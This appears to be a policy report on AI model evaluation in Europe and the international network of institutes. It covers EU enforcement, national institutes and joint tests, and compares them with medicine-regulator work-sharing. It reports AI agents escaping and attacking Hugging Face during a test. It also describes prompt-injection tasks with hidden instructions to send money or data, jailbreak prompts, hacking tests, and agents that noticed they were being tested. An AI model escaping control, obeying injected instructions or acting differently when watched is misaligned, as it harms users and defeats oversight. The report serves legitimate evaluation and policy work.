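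The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If that is right, the Office would have to test models or inspect the developers' monitoring, because even with better questionnaires, developers can't report what they haven't noticed.

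In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Formal proceedings would examine whether the companies broke the law, and could lead to a separate evaluation under Article 92.

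### Is the Office too slow?

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had earlier called for more staff, said in the autumn that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes this fast, and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's newsletter. The newsletter also summarises a New York Times article that describes the technical skill needed for enforcement as still being developed. In November, a group of campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

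Virkkunen replied that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow. At a summit in Dublin in October, she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

Four months isn't slow by the Commission's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it sent the social network X a first request in October 2023, opened formal proceedings that December, and issued a fine two years later. If the Office took that long to judge a frontier model, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time it finished. Requests for information are a sensible way for a regulator to start, but an evaluator needs to test the model while the result still matters. The AI Act lets the Office do this without first finding that somebody broke the law.

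The Office also has a legal problem that more staff wouldn't solve. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Another possible argument is that the exemption doesn't cover tests of a model already on the market.

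If the exemption is broad, the Office can demand a model only after release, when attackers may already be using it. UK AISI often sees models before release. The Office could also ask for voluntary early access, but its power to fine developers makes them wary.

### Building the means to test

A consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE, will help the Office with cyber evaluations. It will build tests, study how models could help attackers, and carry out technical assessments when the Office asks for them, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. ITPro suggests that this could lead to mandatory audits before powerful models go on sale in Europe. That would need a change in the law, because the AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose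 model.

Contracting is a reasonable way around the EU's rigid pay scales, but the contractors' staff will learn more from the testing than the Office's own staff, who will still need enough skill to notice when a contractor has done it badly. Consultancies also sell AI services to businesses, so the Commission has to make sure that its contractors don't depend on the developers whose models they test. The contract includes testing for hacking but leaves out biology.

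The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, a post it had struggled to fill. His work includes testing and evaluation. The consortium and the roughly 40 new posts expected in 2027 are the most concrete signs that the EU will have evaluation capacity by then. But hiring 40 people in a year would be quick by the Office's past standards, and new testers would then need time to build their own tests.

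Some of the Office's judgements will depend on the developers even if it hires everyone it wants. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code of Practice lets developers set many of the standards they must meet. When OpenAI measured the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, for example, it counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look safer. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, on which developers would have to state and explain their own.

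That would make the documents easier to compare. But if the Office ran the same test on both models and counted refusals the same way, it wouldn't need to rely on the developers' numbers. This is a good reason to spend scarce staff time on a few evaluations rather than a thorough reading of 30 sets of answers.

### Hungary's plan to put EU teams inside laboratories

Hungary wants to go much further. In October it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, who would join developers' work while a model was being developed and tested. They would assess risks and could slow down or stop work on a model they judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, repeated the proposal at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He argued that Europe would be much more effective acting together than country by country, and that developers' voluntary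 commitments weren't enough, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

The paper also recommends a network of national contact points in case a developer loses control of a model. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the evaluators would need security clearance in advance.

Embedded testers would close the gap before release. They would also see the developer's own test results and how much time pressure its staff were under, which is hard to learn from a formal reply written by lawyers. Such a posting would be excellent training for small members. An Estonian who spent a year in a laboratory could return to run the national unit.

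It's much less clear how such a team could stop anything. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the AI Act gives it no power to halt research in San Francisco, and the US government would surely object if it tried. Anthropic committed in September to embedded outside evaluators, so an EU team might get in by invitation. The team could then watch and advise, but the developer could ask it to leave.

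The plan would also need 20 specialists to put teams of four at five developers, about half as many as the Office's safety unit employs. Hungary was one of the six states that had not chosen an authority to enforce the existing rules, so its government could improve European oversight more quickly by choosing one.

### France and Germany build anyway

France and Germany have both set up national institutes even though the EU AI Office already serves them, which implies that a shared evaluator with legal powers is not enough.

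France's institute, INESIA, dates from early 2025 and is the cheaper design. It has no legal existence of its own and brings together four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of data scientists who help French regulators. The French government wanted it to analyse risks to national security, support the enforcement of AI rules and evaluate how well models perform. This avoids the long process of founding a new agency, but the staff have other jobs and are split among four employers.

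INESIA directly complements the Office in at least one way, because its member LNE also belongs to the consortium that will build tests for the Office. What LNE learns in one role should help it in the other. Through LNE, France can influence the shared tests more than its single seat on the Board would suggest, an advantage that states without a comparable laboratory lack.

On 31 August the German government formally announced DE-AISI, the institute it had approved in June. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its present form as a "nucleus" in Berlin, in which the BSI deals with security and the Bundesnetzagentur with safety. Germany had promised to support such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the decision alone took two years. The government wants the institute to judge the risks and opportunities of advanced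 models for Germany, and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society.

Besides the treaty rule on national security, Pralle and colleagues give another good reason for evaluating AI nationally. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market and its ability to spread widely, not by how badly it would affect one country. If a model could break into software that only German local governments use, the danger might be too local for the Office to spend time on. The institute could also study specialised models outside the act's rules for general-purpose models, such as genome-trained models that might help someone design a pathogen.

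Until Germany has its own capacity to evaluate AI, it depends on what foreign institutes choose to share. Estonia would be even more dependent on them, because it has no prospect of building that capacity.

The German government insists that DE-AISI will complement the Office, but that will depend on which tests the institute runs. Its first priority is cybersecurity, which is also the subject of the Office's consortium. If both run similar hacking tests on the same released models, Germany will get very little for its money. If the institute tests models against copies of German systems, uses classified information, or gets voluntary access before release, it will learn things that the Office can't.

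In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) says Germany should settle this division of labour from the start. He also asks who will act when DE-AISI, which has no powers of its own, finds something serious.

Under EU law, DE-AISI could tell the Bundesnetzagentur about a model, and the Bundesnetzagentur could ask the Commission to evaluate it. Pralle and colleagues see this route as a danger, because a developer that had shared a model confidentially would worry that the institute might report it. They suggest that the institute should give regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer.

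This would protect access but make the institute less useful in the cases that matter most. A general warning that some models can attack controllers doesn't help the Commission decide which one to restrict. Agreeing on an exception with developers beforehand might work better. DE-AISI would keep ordinary findings confidential but inform the Office if a developer failed to fix a serious danger by a set date. Some developers would refuse those terms, and the institute would then have to choose between seeing fewer models and being unable to act on what it saw.

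Germany could also hurt the Office by hiring its staff. Proposals for DE-AISI's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, more than the EU set aside to establish the entire AI Office. To pay competitive salaries, Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a federally owned limited company, exempt from the rule that normally stops publicly funded bodies from paying more than comparable federal jobs. A German specialist in Brussels might then get a better offer from the institute. The other 26 members would lose from this unless Germany shared the institute's findings.

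### Estonia and Finland turn to Brussels

Estonia and Finland sent a joint letter before EU leaders met in Dublin in November to discuss AI. They asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents, and warned that Europe needs to be able to independently evaluate the most advanced models and their risks. They also called for investment in European frontier models, according to Calea Europeană, which cites Politico.

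The letter doesn't rule out national institutes, but it puts the main burden on the EU, which makes sense for two countries of their size. The letter is also a mild criticism of the Office, because three months after its enforcement powers began, two of the most digitally advanced members were still asking for the evaluation capacity it was supposed to provide.

A small member state such as Estonia benefits from relying on Brussels because the Commission can question developers that would ignore Estonia, and the EU budget pays. But so far the AI Office has served Estonia as a regulator, not as a testing laboratory. If a new model appeared tomorrow, Estonia would probably learn more about the model's hacking ability from UK AISI's website than from the AI Office. In a crisis, Estonia would also have to wait for the Office to decide what to test, while Germany could at least consult its own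 experts.

### Norway and Switzerland

Norway isn't an EU member, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most single-market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Before the AI Act can take effect there, the EU and the three states have to add it to the EEA Agreement. Norway also needs its own law, and its government published a draft in 2025.

Adopting the AI Act would give Norway the same rules as Estonia but less say in them, because the three EEA states outside the EU (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can usually attend EU committees but not vote. Enforcement is also awkward, because a separate body, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, often does for these states what the Commission does for EU members. Building a second AI Office for about six million people would make little sense. The practical choice is to accept the Office's findings in Norway, even though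 Norway would have no vote on the Board.

Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA, and its government decided in 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI instead of copying the AI Act. A Swiss company that sells a model in the EU still has to follow the act. But if the Commission made a developer withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, the developer could still sell it in Switzerland.

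Both countries may get some of the Office's work for free. Schwab and colleagues say researchers disagree about how much. Some think developers can give European customers extra documents and risk assessments while giving everyone else the minimum, because the underlying model stays the same. Others think the European standard becomes the global one, because the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself and making a different version for each market would be expensive.

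If the AI Office got a developer to train a model to refuse to help with certain attacks, Swiss hospitals would probably benefit along with Estonian ones. But the documents explaining what the model could do before the change would stay in Brussels. Switzerland could try to negotiate for access, because the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. It would need a regulator with the relevant powers to sign one, and staff who could use the documents.

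Norway and Finland also lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Neither Norway nor Switzerland was among the ten founding members of the Network, so they have not taken part in its joint tests either.

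## Joint testing by the international network of institutes

Nine countries and the EU pool some of their testing much more loosely, through the Network. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they published three joint testing exercises, which are the best evidence so far of what institutes can do together without a shared law or budget.

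### A mission statement and a coordinator

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement rather than a treaty. It has no shared testing budget and no right to access any model. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported more than $11 million in funding at the launch, but it was for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated pictures and voices.

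ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the United States was the Network's first chair. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. As coordinator, Britain leads the drafting of guidance, but it can't make another member pay for a test or make a developer supply a model. The members also have their own agendas. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

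Of the eleven jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues say have an evaluation body, three (Germany, India and Switzerland) were still outside the Network in July 2026. Germany and Estonia take part only through the EU AI Office.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | What other members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore | Gave advice and discussed the results |
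| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Translated prompts and graded answers |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Translated tasks, graded answers, wrote new tasks |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Britain, EU AI Office, Australia | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results |

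The United States helped run the pilot but isn't on the participant list of either later exercise, while the other nine members are on both. (Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participating countries, one more than the reports themselves.) Nobody gave a reason for the American absence. The hacking testers still used a version of one of their two test suites from CAISI, the US institute.

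### One model, three different scores

For the pilot, technical staff from the three institutes met every week in October and November 2024 to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They wanted to find out whether three institutes testing the same model would get the same results. They used public question sets and knew that at least two of these were too easy to separate strong models, but this didn't matter much for their purpose.

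The three institutes at first got different scores for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The American institute measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%, though all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes then swapped code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how the software picked the final answer out of the text and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

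On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the scores differed although nobody had made a mistake. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two gave basic instructions, and only Singapore added worked examples. If a government had restricted any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered the rule.

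The Americans alone also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers wrote their worked examples in English, which may have made the model seem less capable in the other languages than it was.

Singapore's institute is one of the more experienced, yet working alone it could easily have published the incorrect figure of 89.9%. The institutes caught the error in the pilot because they compared raw logs as well as scores. Comparing logs was easy because the model was public and the logs contained no trade secrets.

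### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language exercise, which checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the two models being tested, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language graded the same answers, and their grades took precedence over the model's.

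On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points on the same category of harm, so a ministry choosing between them for Kenyan users would learn little from their English scores.

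English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. A typical bad answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

The judge model also misgraded answers like that. When someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair, the tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted the answer because it included a warning, although the human grader had rejected it for helping with the request. The judge model and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

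An 18.9% disagreement is larger than the gap between English and the other languages, which the exercise was meant to measure. An institute that tested Japanese safeguards using only an automated judge couldn't tell whether it had found a difference between languages or a weakness in its judge. Running more prompts wouldn't help if the judge kept making the same mistake.

Human grading had problems too, as most languages had few graders. Most results also come from a single run. Canada handled Cantonese, where machine translation repeatedly produced Mandarin instead. Its graders wrote the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer worked as tests under Canadian law.

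The Network is better placed than UK AISI to do this work because it has members who speak the languages. But between them, the two later exercises covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. Estonian could be added with fairly little work. If a speaker needs five minutes to check each of 699 translated prompts and three minutes to grade each of 1,398 answers from two models (both times are invented), the job takes about 128 hours, or 17 working days. That is close to the 20 days that the sketch of a five-person Estonian unit allowed for such a test.

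### Agents with access to money and private data

For the July 2025 exercise, Singapore set up two models as agents with tools and gave them 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages this time included Hindi but not Cantonese or Malay.

In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. This trick is called prompt injection. Other requests were innocent but risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were imitations, so no agent could do real damage.

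*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight model 23%. The best result in any language was 57%. Even the weaker model in the language exercise had averaged 73.7%, but the models and tasks were different, so the results are only loosely comparable.

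A pass rate of 46% reflects competence as well as safety. The graders also failed an agent that refused an innocent request or couldn't work its tools, so the other 54% of cases weren't necessarily dangerous. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such a failure. Canada's team found that the score can mislead in Farsi, where both models resisted hidden instructions better than in English, apparently because they weren't capable enough to follow them. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

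The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

Two judge models graded the agents, and both did worse than the single judge in the language exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average. One task told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed it as innocent. In most languages the judges were too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

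Suppose people pass 46% of an agent's answers, and an automated judge's verdicts differ from theirs on 23% of all answers. The judge's pass rate would be 69% if all its errors were too lenient and 23% if all were too strict. A government that has only the judge's score can't tell a fairly safe agent from a poor one, so it still has to pay people to read a sample of the answers.

Some agents noticed that the task wasn't real. One invented an identity, used it to apply for an American social security number, and advised using such simulations responsibly. In English, the graders found at least two cases like this for the larger model and five for the smaller. They couldn't tell what the agents would have done had they believed the task was real.

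The smaller contributions were often the most distinctive. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the mobile payment service M-Pesa. Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service for the Hindi version. France wrote a better prompt for the judge. South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Australia relied on five outside research groups for expertise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), so a state can evidently take part with very few specialists of its own.

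### Agents that hack

The EU AI Office was one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Office therefore tested models a year before it could demand access to a closed one, though its tests were voluntary and only on open models.

The testers used two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Intercode, which has 79 fairly easy tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 professional-level ones. They gave each model ten attempts at every task. In one set of runs, the better model, which the report calls Model E, solved about two thirds of Intercode and a tenth of Cybench. Model F solved 57% of Intercode and 8% of Cybench.

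The testers then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. When they removed the Python tool, the models ran Python through the command line instead. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had hit the lower limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. Model F often gave up long before it reached the limit. Repeating a task made the estimated success rate more precise for about the first five attempts, and further attempts added little.

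Temperature mattered only for Model E, whose success rate fell as the setting rose. The list of lessons at the end of the report wrongly attributes this effect to Model F, and UK AISI's web summary repeats the error, although three separate analyses in the body of the report show the effect in Model E. The error is small, but an evaluator who read only the summary would be wrong about which model was sensitive to temperature.

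Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of them, such as a missing file or a dead internet connection, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task referred to encrypt.txt when the file was actually called encrypt.py, and this caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues think the affected tasks were still solvable and that a stronger model would probably have found a way round the faults, but the scores may be too low. Such faults make it more likely that a model is wrongly judged safe, which is the more harmful kind of error for a government.

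The joint exercise's lessons about procedure will last longer than its numbers. Its finding that 2.5 million tokens is enough was out of date within a year. By April 2026, UK AISI's token limit for Mythos Preview was forty times the one in the exercise, and even that was too low to show the model's full ability. The advice to find the point where extra tokens stop helping is still sound.

### What the members have agreed on

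After the San Diego meeting the members set down what they agreed on, in a document published in February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it in ordinary use;
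- check their results for faults, even when money is short;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that a non-specialist can understand;
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Nobody is likely to object to any of this. The disagreements are over five questions the members left open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, what to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a finished product instead of the model inside it.

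The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued more detailed guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It turns several lessons from the joint exercises into instructions, such as comparing a judge model with human graders on a sample, keeping full logs, starting with small trial runs, and watching for models that cheat or notice they are being tested.

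The pilot had shown that better instructions can raise a score by nine points, but the guidance warns that an evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do. It suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score.

Splitting a test set between tuning and final scoring works badly when the set is small. Intercode has 79 tasks, so about 20 would be left for the final score. If a model solves half of them, the margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points either way. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks would do better to tune on a different test.

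The guidance doesn't cover agents, red teaming, uplift studies, building new tests, or interpreting results, so it leaves out most of what UK AISI did with Mythos Preview. A new institute in Tallinn could use it to run a decent question set in its first month, but would get little help with the tests that ministers worry about most. The Network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which came out a year after the joint exercise on agents.

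Individual members have also written about the open questions. France's INESIA has good advice for a unit of five with little money, which is to start from the decision a test should inform, ask which results would change it, and run a cheap test before an expensive one. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with finished products, which are what a hospital buys. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous test material and ways to defeat safeguards.

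The Network published three sets of joint tests in its first eight months and then turned to writing guidance. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no fourth joint exercise.

### Early access stayed outside the Network

The published exercises don't show that the Network has ever pooled pre-deployment access. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and the two models in the hacking tests were all openly available. The fraud exercise used one closed model as an agent and another as a judge. The report doesn't name them, but it describes no early access and no version without safeguards, so the testers probably used the ordinary commercial service, which any of the nine participants could have bought.

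Members may have exchanged early findings privately. But membership didn't get the EU AI Office access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and it didn't protect Britain's early access in September.

Joint testing gives a member practice, a check on its methods, and tests in its own language. These are valuable to a new institute and require little beyond staff time. But the exercises don't give governments early warning. Kenya can't use them to predict what next month's model will do, and the reports came out too late to affect the release of the models they covered. It would be unfair to call the exercises a failure for this reason, since the members said they were studying methods and that the results were secondary.

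### What Britain and America should tell the others

The Network could provide early warning without any new right of access if the members that see unreleased models told the rest what they found. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that they mostly shouldn't share their findings. She sorts information into three groups by asking whether it could help someone build or misuse powerful AI if it leaked, and whether it is sensitive or belongs to a developer.

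| Default | Information |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole Network | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results once the model is on sale |
| Keep from the Network, perhaps tell a trusted ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other trade secrets, reports of security breaches at developers |

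Thurnherr sees benefits in sharing. If institutes agree on methods, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Sharing also builds trust and lets other institutes contribute sooner. For the last group in the table, she thinks the risks are greater. More recipients make a leak more likely, and a description of how testers got dangerous help out of a model is also useful to an attacker.

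The other danger is that developers stop cooperating. A developer that learned officials in nine other countries were discussing its unreleased product might not share the next one. Some of those countries have their own AI companies, such as France's Mistral, which competes with the American developers. If UK AISI lost its access, the other members would lose even the findings it publishes now.

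So far the Network has behaved much as Thurnherr recommends, sharing methods, software and results on released models. But she asks what serves Britain and the United States, and considers the interests of Kenya or Estonia only as far as sharing with them helps those two. For a state that can't test closed models itself, test results from before a model's release are the most valuable item in the table.

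She also treats Britain and the United States as partners in the same position, because both host frontier companies. After the events of 2026, Britain could upset the White House as well as the developer by passing findings to the Network without permission, so the case for caution is stronger than when she wrote.

Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and should be divided further. "Results before release", for example, could mean a full log of an attack, or a single sentence saying that a model due within weeks can break into small, weakly defended company networks. The sentence would give Estonian hospitals time to install updates, and an attacker would learn very little from it. It would still reveal something about an unreleased product, so UK AISI would have to agree on the wording with the developer beforehand. Some developers would refuse, but this is a much smaller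 request than admitting nine more testers.

She also warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute has the same blind spots. The earlier formula for two evaluators shows when this matters. In an invented example, each misses a danger 20% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, so both miss it 7% of the time. If common methods raise the correlation to 0.5 without making either institute more accurate, the joint risk rises to 12%. If the shared lessons also halve each institute's error rate, the joint risk falls to 5.5%. Singapore's corrected maths score suggests that new institutes have a lot to gain from comparing their work. Experienced institutes gain less, and should probably keep some tests private.

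In 2024 some researchers proposed formal tiers of membership, so that a core group could handle sensitive material while the others shared the rest. The Network's later documents list ten members without ranking them. The members still have an informal ranking, since Britain and Singapore led most of the joint testing and Britain has access to closed models that Kenya doesn't. Formal tiers might have persuaded developers to let a few more institutes see results early, but a small state in the outer tier would have received roughly what it receives now.

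## Dividing the work and relying on each other's results

In the Network's joint exercises, several institutes worked on the same test. They would save more effort if each tested something different and the others trusted its findings. Regulators call this reliance. The UN's health agency, WHO (2020), defines it for medicines as giving "significant weight" to another trusted body's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying authority stays "independent, responsible and accountable" for what it decides.

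Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model can break into small, weakly defended networks, and Estonia, without repeating the test, tells its hospitals to disconnect their oldest machines. Estonia is relying on Britain's assessment but deciding for itself how to respond. In a joint exercise, it would have helped run the test. Under a common body, the decision would have been made for it, as it would be if the Commission restricted the model across the EU.

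ICMRA, the international coalition of medicines regulators, says in its *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* that reliance can be mutual or one-way. These regulators have practised both kinds for years, so their experience is a useful guide to what AI institutes could do.

### How five regulators review one medicine

The Access Consortium brings together the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which serve about 150 million people. According to *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the first four regulators formed the group in 2007 but didn't try splitting up the review of an application until 2018. The United Kingdom joined in 2020.

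A company that wants to sell a new medicine in at least two of these countries can ask for a joint review. It sends each regulator the same evidence, divided into one module on manufacturing quality, one on laboratory and animal studies, and one on clinical trials. If three regulators take part, each can review one module, and the others then check its report. The Access Consortium's operating procedures (2021) give a target for each step.

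| Step | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Each agency reviews its own module and drafts questions | 90 |
| The other agencies check its report | 25 |
| The agencies agree on one list of questions | 5 |
| The company answers | 30 or 60 |
| Each agency assesses the answers on its module | 25 |
| The other agencies check that assessment | 15 |
| The agencies finish their reports | 5 |
| If necessary, the company answers more questions | 15 |
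| If necessary, the agencies assess those answers | 15 |

This adds up to 225 or 255 days, of which the agencies have 180. They spend 40 of those 180 days checking each other's work.

After that, each agency settles the wording of its own label, consults its own experts if it wants to, and approves or refuses the medicine. A refusal in Canada doesn't bind Switzerland or delay its decision. The procedures call these approvals and refusals "separate sovereign decisions". If the agencies can't agree on what the data show, they can ask for more information and do further review.

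A simple model shows how much work this could save. Suppose n agencies divide an application into n equal parts, a full review of one part takes one unit of work, and checking another agency's review takes q units. Sharing then reduces each agency's work from n units to 1 + (n − 1)q. The Access timetable allows 25 days for checking a review that took 90, so q might be about 0.28, although days on a timetable are only a rough guide to hours of work. With three agencies, each would do 1.6 units instead of 3. With five, each would do 2.1 instead of 5, a saving of 58%. The five agencies would save 80% if they didn't check each other's reviews, but they wouldn't catch each other's mistakes.

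### What the regulators have gained

Access handles few medicines. Geraci and colleagues count 25 approvals of new substances by June 2023. The British regulator, MHRA, lists 13 approvals between May 2022 and October 2025, including new uses of existing medicines, in *Access, new active substance and biosimilar work sharing initiatives*. Australia received ten Access applications in 2024, according to Simpson's *Prescription Medicines Authorisation Branch Update* (2025).

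Switzerland publishes the clearest figures on timing. The table takes them from *Authorisations of human medicinal products with a new active substance* (2026), the annual report of the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic.

| Swiss procedure | Median days, 2024 (medicines) | Median days, 2025 (medicines) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 518 (16) | 480 (12) |
| Access | 328 (5) | 395 (8) |
| Reliance on a foreign approval (the main route) | 463 (10) | 391 (7) |
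| Project Orbis, led by the American regulator | 329 (3) | 321 (2) |
| National fast track | 277 (4) | 288 (6) |

Access was 190 days faster than the standard procedure in 2024 and 85 days faster in 2025. These figures cover only five medicines in 2024 and eight in 2025, so a couple of difficult applications could account for the change. The comparison with the standard procedure is also uneven, because companies choose which medicines to put through Access and may pick the straightforward ones. In 2025 the Swiss regulator took about as long as Access when it simply relied on a foreign approval. The figures measure how long companies waited and don't show how much work the regulators saved.

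A much longer delay comes before the Swiss review starts. For the medicines that Switzerland approved in 2025, companies had typically applied to their first regulator, usually the American one, 569 days before applying in Switzerland, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). In Australia the gap was 700 days. Smaller countries get medicines late mainly because companies apply there late. Simpson's *Prescription Medicines Authorisation Branch Update* (2026) explains that Australian officials value Access partly because it could persuade companies to apply sooner. AI institutes in smaller states have a similar problem, since evaluating a model faster doesn't help much if the developer provides it three months after release.

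Companies have their own doubts about Access. Geraci and colleagues, most of whom work for industry associations, surveyed 108 national branches of drug companies, and 67 had never used Access. Of those, 26 worried that the regulators would reach different decisions and 25 found the process too complicated. Access's five medium-sized markets together are still less attractive than one very large one, and some branches also mentioned that the American and EU regulators don't belong.

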